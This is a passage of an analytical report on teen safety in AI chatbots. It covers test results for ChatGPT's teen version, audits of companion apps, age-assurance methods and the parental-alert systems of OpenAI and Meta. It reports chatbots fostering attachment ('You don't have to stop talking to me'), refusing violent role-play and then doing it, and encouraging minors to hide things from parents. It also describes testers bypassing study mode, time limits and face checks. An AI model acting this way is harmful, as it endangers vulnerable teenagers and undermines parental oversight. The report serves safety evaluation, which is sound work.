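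The fall from 77% to 74% is about six prompts, which could easily be chance. The number of replies that named a hotline fell by about 20, which is harder to dismiss as chance, and the change varied by topic. The share naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource for 27 of 30 ADHD prompts where the clinicians thought none was needed. Such uneven changes look more like a side effect of retraining or new instructions than a decision about when teenagers need a hotline.

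Before the launch, almost every reply to the crisis prompts also contained a question, often about whether the teen was hurt or in danger. Only 13% of the new version's replies did. OpenAI may have cut follow-up questions, which encourage engagement, to make ChatGPT less like a companion. If so, it also removed a safety check. The new replies still included invitations to keep chatting. They were half as long as before but harder to read, at roughly a tenth-grade level instead of an eighth-grade one.

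ChatGPT's replies to the Institute's 168 prompts about relationships and growing up were mostly the same before and after the launch. When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it took the worry seriously but then added, "You don't have to stop talking to me", the same words it had used in the summer. It reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when the risk came from another person, such as a stranger online, but rarely when the risk was the teen's attachment to ChatGPT. It also sometimes said it wouldn't role-play a violent scene and then did so anyway.

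Other features did less than parents might expect. Testers left study mode during parent-set hours by deleting a short tag from the message box, and changed the device's time zone to use ChatGPT when it should have been closed. Reminders to take a break appeared twice in nearly 2,000 prompts. OpenAI told Axios that it deliberately lets users leave study mode (Fried, 2026, *ChatGPT poses "unacceptable risk" to teens, third-party testing shows*).

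The Institute acknowledges that a change in the underlying model could explain some of these differences, and OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6 Astra in September. The Institute also didn't calculate how well its raters agreed.

### The dispute over alerts and age

The most widely reported finding was about parental alerts. Testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent, and disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. None of these parents received an alert. The whole assessment produced only four alerts, all to parents of accounts on which testers had entered crisis prompts for weeks. The Institute inferred that alerts depend on a history of worrying messages, not on how serious a single message is.

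OpenAI replied that the accounts hadn't finished linking. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "the bulk of their testing" may have ended before parental controls were active. When OpenAI reviewed a draft, it told the Institute that linking takes about three hours. It updated its help page to say so only afterwards. The Institute then checked its accounts, found that some had been linked for less than three hours and some for longer, and stood by its conclusion.

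OpenAI's objection is a good one because it accounts for both results. The new accounts may have produced no alerts because they weren't yet linked, and the old ones may have produced alerts because they were, in which case accumulated history made no difference. The number of new accounts that had been linked for more than three hours when the disclosures began would decide the matter, but the Institute doesn't give it. If there were even four or five, the lack of alerts from them is worrying. Anyone could settle this in a weekend by linking ten accounts, waiting a day and repeating the conversations.

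Before the launch, testers used one linked OpenAI account to send 541 prompts that warranted a crisis resource. The parent received two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. Alerts after the launch came within an hour of testing on the subject, which is an improvement, but they didn't give the time of the conversation and didn't recur as testing continued.

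The Institute also tested whether ChatGPT would notice a child on an adult's account. On accounts registered to 19-year-olds, testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and sometimes gave their age as 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teen version. OpenAI told Axios that its age prediction relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks, and that some weaker protections apply in the meantime. The test lasted about half that time, so it doesn't show that the system fails, only that a user who says they are 13 can spend a week in the adult version.

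OpenAI also said that its own, larger data showed more hotline information reaching users under 18 over the period of the test. Both claims could be true, because the Institute measured a rate on fixed prompts, while the amount of hotline information teens see also depends on how many teens use the chatbot and what they write. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing the rate from its own data.

Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates. The Institute discloses that its funders include such companies and says they have no influence on its findings. OpenAI's funding would be more likely to soften a verdict than to produce a demand that teens stay off ChatGPT, so it gives little reason to doubt that demand. The group's campaign for stricter laws is a more likely source of bias, so its raw percentages deserve more trust than its choice of which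 to put first.

The overall rating, "Unacceptable Risk", is less informative than the percentages because a product could improve a great deal without its rating changing. Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* rates a severe harm as unacceptable if it is anything more than unlikely, and the current minimum rate for detecting a clear crisis is 95%. Few general assistants could meet this standard. Meta AI is also rated "Unacceptable Risk", and the teen version of Google's Gemini is rated one level lower, "High Risk". The standard is defensible when a missed crisis could be fatal.

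### Companion apps and earlier audits

Most older audits tested products that have since changed, so their results are best read as a record of how those products behaved at the time. The audits' most consistent result is that companion chatbots did worse than general assistants.

In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) tested 25 popular chatbots on three teenage emergencies: suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians rated the transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them. They judged 83% of the general assistants' responses appropriate, compared with 22% of the companions'. The assistants gave a specific referral 73% of the time, and the companions 11%. The companions also scored lower on empathy, even though they are sold for their warmth. One researcher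 held all 75 conversations in the first half of 2025, so the exact percentages are out of date, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

Clark (2025), in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, asked ten chatbots acting as therapists or companions to endorse six bad ideas from three fictional teenagers. They did so in 19 of 60 cases (32%). All ten opposed cocaine, but nine supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month and talk only to her AI friends. Three approved a veiled reference to suicide, apparently without understanding it. More than a year later, SAFE-Teen found that newer models had the same weakness with indirect risk. Clark chose the chatbots, played the teenagers and scored the answers himself. He also praised the chatbots and pressed them for a clear position. The 32% therefore shows how often a small, hand-picked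 set of chatbots endorsed bad ideas under pressure.

Campaign groups ran two of the best-known tests of 2025. The Center for Countering Digital Hate had testers pose as teenagers on ChatGPT and reported that it gave dangerous advice, including on doses of medication. OpenAI responded that conversations can begin harmlessly and shift into sensitive territory, according to FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*. ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative had adults use Character.AI on accounts registered to children aged 12 to 15. In Mock and colleagues' summary, characters encouraged the supposed children to hide relationships or medical decisions from their parents, and one offered cannabis to a supposed 15-year-old in role-play. Campaign groups have reason to look for a product's worst replies, so these tests are a poor guide to how common such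 replies were. Character.AI has since closed open-ended chat to minors, and OpenAI has replaced the models involved.

Common Sense Media's earlier reviews reached similar conclusions. In April 2025, its *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) concluded that nobody under 18 should use Character.AI, Nomi or Replika. That November, Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide but still missed other conditions common among teenagers. Its later test of therapy apps, *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens*, found many no safer than general chatbots, though apps that involved licensed professionals did better.

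The best recent comparison of companion chatbots and assistants is *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator and the research group FAR.AI. The study used the public apps rather than APIs. A language model played six people in a suicidal crisis, including a teenage boy and a teenage girl, at two stages, suicidal thoughts and suicide planning. A language model then checked each of the 960 conversations for harmful behaviour by the chatbot.

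At least five harmful behaviours appeared in 77% of conversations with Replika and in 85–93% with three Character.AI characters. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.3, 36% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 17% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. Whether a chatbot is a companion or a general assistant is therefore only a rough guide to its safety, since Grok, xAI's general assistant, did about as badly as the companions. When the user moved from thoughts to planning, GPT-5.5's rate fell from 23% to 10%, but Grok's rose from 65% to 100%. Grok recognised the crisis in 85% of conversations, which again suggests that noticing a risk and handling it are separate skills.

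Liao and colleagues had six experts approve the definitions in their scoring scheme, but they report no check of the AI judge's ratings against human ones, so their absolute rates are less reliable than SAFE-Teen's. The broad ranking is more credible because GPT and Claude models also did better than Grok and Gemini in SAFE-Teen, which used a judge from Anthropic instead of OpenAI. The Character.AI figures date from May to July 2026, after the company had closed open-ended chat to minors, so they apply to teenagers who get in as adults, not to those the company has identified as minors.

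Younger children have been studied less. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) introduces KIDBench, a test for ages 7 to 11 that compares prompts that give no hint of a child, prompts that imply one, and explicit instructions about age. In longer simulated conversations, response quality fell by up to 0.96 points on a five-point scale, and safety varied between languages. Mock and colleagues list other tests for minors, including MinorBench, SproutBench and KORA, but only KORA and one other score a whole conversation.

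### Whether a failed reply predicts harm

None of these tests followed a teenager. To get from a failure rate to a number of young people harmed, one would need something like

harm = conversations × share in which the risk arises × failure rate × chance that a failure makes things worse

The tests estimate the third term, but only for situations that experts chose because they are hard. Companies could supply the first two terms from their own records. Nobody has measured the last term, which surely varies by criterion. Helping someone prepare a suicide attempt could be fatal. Telling a 16-year-old that her nightmares sound like PTSD breaks SAFE-Teen's rule on diagnosis, but it might frighten one girl and persuade another to see a doctor.

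Omissions, such as not naming a hotline, are even harder to judge because nobody knows whether crisis referrals work. Without that evidence, the clinicians' criteria are the best available standard. But those criteria come from practice with human helpers, and a teenager may respond differently to a question about safety from a chatbot than from a nurse.

The teen-aware prompt in SAFE-Teen removed more than two fifths of all failures but did not change the response to indirect suicide risk. It might therefore protect many teenagers from unhealthy attachment while preventing very few deaths. A large drop in the overall failure rate can leave the outcome people fear most nearly unchanged.

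## How a provider decides who is a minor

Teen-aware prompts, parental alerts and bans on romantic role-play help only the teenagers a provider has recognised as teenagers. Providers try to recognise them through age assurance, which is any method of establishing a user's age. They can ask for a date of birth, predict age from behaviour, estimate it from a face or check an identity document.

How accurate the method has to be depends on what happens to the minors it finds. *Age Assurance Online* (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026) separates services that give minors safer default settings from those that block them. ChatGPT gives minors safer defaults, while Character.AI blocks them from open-ended chat. A boy about to lose a character he has talked to for a year has a strong reason to lie about his age, while one who gets his algebra explained either way has little reason to.

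### The four methods

Asking for a date of birth is cheap, shuts nobody out and gives an exact answer if the user is honest, but many children are not. Rescorla and colleagues cite research for Ofcom, the British communications regulator, in which a third of children aged 8 to 17 were listed on social media as 18 or older. Parents often know about this. In an Australian study, they or other carers had helped to set up 77% of the accounts in question. Declared age still identifies many minors. State attorneys general counted 2.1 million American accounts on Character.AI whose users had declared an age under 18, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*.

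Age prediction uses a model to estimate from account and usage data whether a user is under 18. The provider usually has this data already, so most users don't have to do anything. But the model needs some usage history, so it is weakest on new accounts. A teenager who is correctly identified can also get around the prediction by opening a new account. The model will also misclassify some adults whose usage resembles a teenager's, such as a tutor who asks about middle-school fractions every evening. Rescorla and colleagues found little independent research on how often such systems are wrong.

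For a face estimate, the user takes a selfie or a short video and a model estimates their age from it. This works well for a 40-year-old but badly for anyone near 18, because people just under and just over 18 look alike. The American standards agency NIST tested 33 systems on visa photographs, and the best was wrong by 2.7 years on average. An Australian test of Yoti, a company that sells these checks, used better pictures and found an average error of one year for 18-year-olds. Even then, a threshold of 18 would have let in about 25% of 17-year-olds and turned away more than half of 18-year-olds.

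Many services therefore pass only people who look a few years over the limit and ask the rest for a document, which puts most of the burden on young adults. Error rates also tend to be higher for women and for people with darker skin. Some people can't use the method, such as those who cover their face for religious reasons.

A 17-year-old who fails can try again in different light. If each attempt had an independent 25% chance of success, the chance of passing at least once in three attempts would be

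1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58%

The real chance is lower because each attempt uses the same face, but age estimates for the same face still vary. Rescorla and colleagues reproduce NIST's results for one 58-year-old man, whose estimated age changed from frame to frame within a one-minute video. A provider could limit the number of attempts, but it would then have to keep records of people who failed, many of them children. Users have also fooled face checks. One got past the check on Discord, a chat service, by showing the camera a video-game character that could make the required facial expressions.

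An identity document gives an exact date of birth, and the user normally adds a selfie to show that the document is theirs. The main errors come from fake or borrowed documents. The method also excludes people who have no documents. In a 2023 survey, 9% of American adults had no valid driver's licence, and adults under 30 were among the most likely to lack one. Face checks also fail most often for this age group, so some 19-year-olds can't prove their age by either method.

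Few children have such documents, so they can't easily prove that they are 13 rather than 12. In practice, enforcing the usual minimum age for chatbots depends mostly on what children or their parents say the child's age is. A system that only separates minors from adults will probably place an 11-year-old it identifies as a minor in a version designed for teens.

### OpenAI's age prediction

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT's consumer plans on January 20, 2026, with the European Union to follow some weeks later. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model considers how long an account has existed, the times of day it is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. A later help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics of conversation. OpenAI doesn't say how much each signal counts. Activity at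 eleven on a school morning might suggest an adult, but it could also come from a teenager on holiday.

The system favours the teen version in two ways. An estimate that a user is under 18 overrides a stated adult age, and OpenAI says it defaults to the safer experience when it isn't confident of a user's age or has incomplete information. Read literally, that default would cover almost every new account. But the adult-registered test accounts described earlier never switched to the teen version, so the system seems to accept a stated adult age despite considerable doubt, at least in the first week.

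Predictions can change, so an adult who has used the ordinary version for months may get an email saying that the account now has teen protections. The account keeps working, and the user can have the protections removed by proving their age to Persona, an identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government document or both. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. After the check, OpenAI stops running age prediction on that account.

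In January OpenAI promised that adults wrongly placed in the teen version would "always" have a fast, simple way to verify their age. But according to its autumn help page, only adults whom a new prediction has moved out of the adult version can verify at any time. For others the option depends on the account, and a fault in the mobile app was showing it to people who couldn't use it. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults were getting stuck in the teen version during the roll-out, and that some saw the check as an invasion of privacy. There is no public figure for how many adults this affects.

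In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the system had also made the opposite error, at times misclassifying about 12% of minors as adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* combines this with the Journal's figure of about 100 million weekly users under 18 and concludes that millions of teenagers could be affected.

Twelve million is probably too high, because teenagers who give their real age get the teen protections whatever the model predicts. If a third of teenage users claimed to be adults, as in Ofcom's research on social media, a 12% error rate would leave about four million in the adult version. That is a rough guess, and the error rate may have changed since the spring. These errors would matter more if ChatGPT's adult version included erotic chat, which OpenAI had planned to launch in early 2026. In March 2026 it postponed the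 launch indefinitely, partly because of internal concerns and technical problems.

### Character.AI, Meta and Snap

Character.AI announced its system for judging users' ages in October 2025, along with its ban on open-ended chat for minors (Nolan, 2025). The system starts with data the company already has, which Rescorla and colleagues list as login information, activity on the site and some signals from third parties. At the time of the announcement, the company also judged age by the type of character a user chose to talk to, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. Character choice is a weak signal on its own, since many adults enjoy stories about high school.

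Users whom Character.AI flags as minors can verify their age with a selfie or, if that fails, by uploading a document to Persona. Character.AI says it never sees the documents. At launch the checks ran only in the United States, and PiunikaWeb (2025) found users in Brazil, Canada and New Zealand who had noticed no change. It also reported that the system had flagged some American adults as minors, but their settings had no option to verify. Adults in that position lose Character.AI's main feature, whereas on ChatGPT they would get a more cautious chatbot.

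Meta runs what it calls an "adult classifier" on Facebook and Instagram. According to Rescorla and colleagues, Meta trained it on profile information, such as the account's creation date, and on how people interact with content. Meta puts users it classifies as teenagers into Teen Accounts, whose settings they can't loosen without a parent's consent. Meta probably has more data on its users than a company that runs only a chatbot, because many people have used its apps for years. This description doesn't cover WhatsApp, where Meta AI is also available.

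Snap's last risk assessment of My AI showed that the company uses the lower of a user's stated and inferred ages. A 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 would therefore get the adult version only if Snap also took them for an adult. But a 25-year-old whom Snap took for 16 would be treated as 16, even if they had given their real age. Snap doesn't seem to have published how it infers age or how often its estimates are wrong.

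### Why no threshold removes both errors

A prediction model typically gives each account a score, such as an estimated probability that the user is under 18. The provider picks a threshold and puts every account that scores above it into the teen version. A lower threshold is stricter because the provider needs less evidence to treat someone as a minor.

Suppose a provider has 1,000 accounts, and 100 of them belong to minors. The numbers in this example are invented, though the first column happens to match the 12% reported for ChatGPT.

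| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minors in the teen version | 88 | 95 |
| Minors missed | 12 | 5 |
| Adults misplaced | 45 | 180 |
| Adults as a share of the teen version | 34% | 65% |

The stricter threshold catches seven more minors but also puts 135 more adults in the "teen" version. Adults outnumber minors nine to one, so even a modest error rate among adults misplaces many of them, and most users of the "teen" version would then be over 18.

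Moving the threshold further can't fix this, because some 17-year-olds and some 19-year-olds use a chatbot in the same way and get the same score. Any threshold that flags those 17-year-olds also flags those 19-year-olds. The provider can avoid missing any minors by treating everyone as a teenager, which misplaces all 900 adults, or avoid misplacing adults by treating everyone as an adult, which misses every minor. A better model could reduce both errors at once, but some overlap would remain. Rescorla and colleagues similarly conclude that no age assurance system can keep out every minor without also blocking large numbers of adults.

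Choosing between the two thresholds therefore takes a judgement about how bad each error is. If missing one minor is as bad as misplacing w adults, the thresholds are equally good when

12w + 45 = 5w + 180

which gives w ≈ 19. Someone who thinks a missed minor is worse than 19 misplaced adults should prefer the stricter threshold. No engineer can work out w from the data, because it depends on what the two versions of the chatbot do. When the adult version differs only in how it handles gore, 19 may be too many adults to inconvenience for one minor. When it offers erotic role-play, 19 looks cheap. A provider could reasonably use different thresholds for different features.

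Overall accuracy is a misleading way to compare the two thresholds. The looser one classifies 94% of accounts correctly and the stricter one 82%, but a system that called every user an adult would score 90% without protecting any minors, so parents learn very little from a company that publishes a single accuracy figure.

The appeal process also affects this trade-off. If five in six of the misplaced adults reach the adult version by taking a selfie, the stricter threshold leaves 30 of them misplaced instead of 180, which makes it much easier to defend. But if six of the 95 minors also pass the selfie check, the number of minors in the adult version rises from 5 to 11, which removes most of the stricter threshold's benefit. The provider has to set a threshold for the selfie check too, with the same trade-off.

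### The dispute over certainty

Child-safety groups tend to think the companies are willing to miss too many minors. The Youth AI Safety Institute wants OpenAI to keep teens off ChatGPT until it can offer them a safe version. Keeping them off would require much stricter age checks than OpenAI has now. Advocates praised Character.AI's ban when it was announced, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that there were questions about how the company would verify ages.

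The best argument for more certainty is that minors who lie about their age are probably more likely than other minors to want what the teen version forbids, such as romantic role-play. The 12 missed minors in the example might then account for a third of the conversations that parents worry about, so a provider that caught 88% of minors would prevent far less than 88% of those conversations.

This is a good reason to try to catch more of them, but providers can't be completely certain who is a minor. A teenager can use an older brother's face or licence to pass the check, and many parents would help. In Australian research that Rescorla and colleagues cite, 34% of parents and carers said they were willing to help a child get round the country's minimum age for social media. A complete ban also gives teenagers more reason to evade the check than a teen version does, so if a provider replaces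 its teen version with a ban, more of them may claim to be adults.

Privacy and free-speech advocates object that a provider has to check adults to find the minors. If the provider in the example asked every user for an identity document, 900 adults would have to identify themselves so that it could find 100 minors. People ask chatbots about abortion, debts and violent partners, and some won't ask if a company can connect the question to their passport. In the United States this is also a free-speech objection, because those adults would be giving up lawful speech to avoid the check.

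The data can also leak or be shared. In 2025, hackers obtained identity documents that Discord had collected for age checks. Yoti says it deletes face images as soon as it has estimated an age, but EFF, a digital-rights group, points to research that found many trackers in Yoti's app and website. These could reveal to data brokers that somebody was verifying their age. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* warns that smaller firms, which are watched less closely than the largest ones, may be tempted to use age data for advertising, and cites Character.AI's broad privacy terms as an example.

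Character.AI's bankruptcy has made the worry more concrete. In October 2026, a coalition of 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect children in any sale of the business, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026). By late November, 42 attorneys general were trying to stop the sale of users' chat histories, including sensitive conversations with minors, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* (2026). The dispute is about chats rather than identity documents, but it shows that a company's promises about data may be less reliable once it has creditors.

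The usual reply to the privacy objection to universal document checks is that few providers carry them out. OpenAI asks for a selfie or a document mainly from adults who want to leave the teen version, and they can keep using ChatGPT if they refuse. This answers the objection fairly well, but it creates another privacy problem, because OpenAI has to analyse everybody's habits and topics of conversation instead. Adults who dislike this can stop it by verifying their age with Persona, if their account allows it, but Persona then briefly holds a picture of their face.

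Zero-knowledge proofs could ease this conflict. They let a phone that holds a digital identity document use cryptography to prove that its owner is over 18, without revealing the owner's name, face or birthday to the chatbot company or an outside checker. Rescorla and colleagues consider this one of the most private options, but it isn't yet widely available, and it would still exclude adults who have no suitable document or phone. It also can't stop an adult from unlocking a phone for a child.

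The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposes mandatory age checks for all users. Writing for ITIF, Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that legislators are applying to chatbots a remedy that already failed on social media. Ambrose says age verification and bans cut children off from useful tools and inconvenience adults without addressing the actual risks. Ambrose wants Congress to require phones and computers to offer an optional "child flag", which a parent would set once per device. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content if it is set.

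The proposal's strength is that it collects almost no data. A family that wants protection gets it on every app at once, and adults without children never have to prove their age. Device-based checks are also becoming more common elsewhere, including in California's new child-safety laws (McConvey, 2026, *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*).

But an optional flag works only if a parent turns it on, and in the Pew survey only about half of parents said their teen used chatbots. The children of the other half may need protection more. A teenager can also use a friend's old phone or a shared family computer. For years most social media platforms only asked for a birthday, so the failure of age checks there is good evidence against relying on declared age, but little evidence about age prediction or face checks.

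A provider could use both the flag and age prediction, treating a flagged device as proof that its user is a minor and running its prediction model only on everyone else. The model would then have fewer minors to identify, so the provider could set a looser threshold and misclassify fewer adults as minors, while missing no more minors than before.

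## Monitoring conversations and alerting parents

Once a provider has recognised a user as a teenager, it can check their conversations for signs of danger and bring in a person when it finds them. OpenAI and Meta both do this and will alert a parent in serious cases. But an alert can reach a parent only if the family has already linked accounts, and neither company seems to have published how many families have.

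### What happens to a message

Suppose a 15-year-old writes to ChatGPT, "I can't do this any more." She may be thinking about suicide or struggling with her chemistry homework. The language model starts a reply, and separate software scores her message for signs of risk. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, blocklists and reasoning models (models that work through a problem in writing before they answer) among the company's detection tools.

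The quickest response is to change what the chatbot writes. OpenAI says in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that since early 2023 it has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and use supportive language instead. It also blocks forbidden replies more strictly for minors.

The software can also pass the conversation to a different model. OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. In its tests, reasoning models had applied safety rules more consistently and had been harder to manipulate. By late October OpenAI was rerouting sensitive conversations this way. This helps only if the software notices the distress, so a child who only hints at it may stay with a faster, non-reasoning model.

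If the girl makes clear that she is thinking of suicide, ChatGPT should refer her to a crisis line, which is 988 in the United States and the Samaritans in Britain. Everything up to this point takes seconds, and no person has seen her message.

Human review is slower but can use more context. A trained reviewer reads the surrounding conversation and looks for patterns in earlier use, which should be enough to tell whether the girl is in despair or just asking about chemistry. If the reviewer finds a serious concern and her account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI notifies the parent.

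The companies have been most hesitant about contacting emergency services. In August 2025, OpenAI would report a user to the police for an imminent threat to others, but not for a risk of suicide, because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private. A month later, OpenAI said in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it was working out when to contact emergency services about a teen, for example if a life was in immediate danger and no parent could be reached. Its April 2026 account of the system still mentions police referrals only for harm to others. In the most serious cases of self-harm, ChatGPT urges the user to seek emergency help.

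Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) announced that the company was also building a way to contact emergency services when a conversation with Meta AI suggests an imminent risk of suicide, whether the user is a teen or an adult. Meta already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals in 2025. Private chats are harder to judge because nobody else has seen them and people test out dark thoughts in them. A police visit could save a teenager's life, but if the reviewer was wrong, it could frighten her badly and teach her never to mention such thoughts again.

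### Risk that builds over weeks

A classifier that checks each message separately will miss signs of suicide risk that appear only when the messages are read together. A boy might write one week that he is tired of everything, the next that he has given his guitar to his brother, and later ask for help with letters to his friends. Thousands of teenagers send each of these messages for ordinary reasons, but very few send all three.

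The effect of combining them is large. Let L be the number of times likelier a message is to come from a teen in crisis than from any other teen. Then

odds after three messages = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

Suppose 0.15% of teens are in crisis, so the odds at the start are about 1 to 666, and L is 10 for each message. Any one of the messages raises the probability of a crisis to only 1.5%, which is far too low to alarm a parent. All three together raise it to 60%. (These values of L are invented, and the calculation assumes that the messages are independent pieces of evidence. In reality they overlap, so the true figure would be lower.)

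Even a simple count of flagged messages over time can help. Adam Raine's family alleges that the number of flags rose steeply in his last months. A system that tracked this number would have detected such a rise, regardless of how it rated any single message.

Tracking people over time reduces their privacy, because the provider has to keep and analyse more of what they confide. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's compromise, the "safety summary". When a conversation raises a serious concern, a specially trained model writes a short factual note about it. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses it in later chats only if it is relevant to a serious risk. If the boy had written about suicide on Monday, ChatGPT should handle his request for help with the letters more carefully on Thursday, even in a new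 chat.

In more than 4,000 of OpenAI's own checks, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some must contain mistakes. If a summary described a girl's short story as her own plans, ChatGPT would be needlessly cautious with her for a while, though that is a much smaller harm than a missed crisis. OpenAI says the summaries are meant to improve ChatGPT's replies, and doesn't say that they trigger alerts to parents.

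The chatbot's behaviour can also deteriorate in a long conversation, even when the danger is obvious. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025, on the day the Raines sued, that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly give a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules.

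OpenAI didn't explain the cause in detail, but one likely reason is that after 300 messages, most of the text the model is continuing is the conversation itself. If the chatbot has gone along with a user for two hours, its most likely next reply will do the same. A classifier that reads only the latest message has an advantage because it treats message 300 as it would treat the first. It can still make mistakes. OpenAI said that when content got past its blocking, the classifier had usually underestimated how severe the content was.

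OpenAI has since reported progress, but its figures are hard to compare. In October 2025 it estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. In May 2026 it reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%. The second test used conversations in which the risk became clear only gradually, and it must have been harder or scored differently, because a 95% rate can't rise by half. OpenAI didn't give the starting rate for that test, and a rise from 20% to 30% would be much less reassuring than one from 60% to 90%.

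### OpenAI's parental controls

OpenAI launched parental controls on September 29, 2025, a month after the Raines filed their suit. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* describes how they worked in autumn 2026. To link their accounts, a parent or teen invites the other by email or phone number, and the other has to accept. A parent can link to several teens, but a teen can link to only one parent, so in a separated family the other parent has no access to the controls.

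A linked parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off memory, voice or image generation. The parent can also stop OpenAI from using the teen's chats to improve its models, which it does by default. The teen can see these settings but can't change them. Some changes apply only to new conversations, so turning a feature off during a worrying chat may not affect that chat. TechRepublic reported that the Family Online Safety Institute tested the earlier controls in November 2025 and found weaknesses, including slow enforcement.

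Parents never see the conversations themselves, but OpenAI notifies them in three situations. The system has alerted parents to serious concerns about self-harm since its launch. In July 2026 OpenAI added alerts for when it closes a teen's account over threats or acts of violence, and in August, with ChatGPT for Teens, it added alerts about eating disorders. The eating-disorder alerts cover ordinary chats but not ChatGPT Work or Codex, OpenAI's tools for longer tasks and for programming.

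OpenAI notifies parents about self-harm or eating disorders only after a trained reviewer confirms the concern. The notice arrives by email, text message or push notification. It names the type of concern and may link to advice, but it contains no transcript, and OpenAI's support staff won't supply one. A parent would learn that their child may be at risk of self-harm, but not whether the child had mentioned a plan.

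OpenAI may need up to a few hours after a family links its accounts before it can send alerts, and the Youth AI Safety Institute received none on its new linked test accounts. Alerts stop when either side unlinks. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) noted at launch that teens could turn the controls off, though OpenAI tells the parent when a teen does so. Alerts also stop if OpenAI's software predicts that the teen has turned 18, so an error in age prediction could end them early. OpenAI notifies the parent in that case too.

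### Meta's alerts and topic lists

On July 16, 2026, Meta announced its own alerts for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026) reported that the alerts would expand to the rest of the world by the end of the year. Instagram already notified parents when a teen repeatedly searched for terms about suicide or self-harm within a short time.

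Meta built a dedicated AI system to find conversations in which a teen refers to hurting themselves, even subtly. A person reviews every flagged chat before an alert goes out. Meta says it is doing this review while it improves its detection, so it may intend to drop the review later. If the teen's meaning is ambiguous, Meta alerts the parent anyway, accepting that some alerts will be unnecessary. OpenAI has also said it would rather raise a false alarm than stay silent, but its stated standard for contacting parents, "signs of acute distress", sounds stricter.

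How well these alerts work also depends on how Meta AI replies. Meta has told it not to discuss suicide with teens and to point them to help instead. If it closes the subject after one message, the detection system has only that message to assess, and the teen might learn not to raise the subject again. Meta asked more than 75 clinicians to review replies to hundreds of prompts, and is using their comments to make Meta AI acknowledge a teen's feelings and end such conversations less abruptly.

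Parents can also see, in very general terms, what their teen has asked Meta AI about in the past seven days. Meta first offered this list of topics in five countries, on Facebook, Messenger and Instagram (Meta, *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI*, 2026). On October 5, 2026, it extended the list to its separate Meta AI app (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026). Parents can also choose a stricter setting called Limited Content, which makes Meta AI decline a wider range of requests.

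The list gives parents little detail. According to Meta's help page *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, it shows at most ten topics, with none of the teen's messages or the chatbot's replies, and the teen sees the same list. A topic can be as broad as "Health and Well-being". The help page explains that a question about any one sub-topic, such as fitness or mental health, brings up all the sub-topics, although Meta's announcement suggests that tapping on a topic narrows it down. Parents would therefore see the same thing whether their child had asked about a sprained ankle or panic attacks.

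The list is therefore close to useless for detecting danger, and a nervous parent could easily read too much into it. It may work better as a way to start a conversation. Meta recommends that parents look at it with their teen and offers open-ended questions, such as whether the teen has ever asked AI something because it felt easier than asking a person.

### Snap and Character.AI

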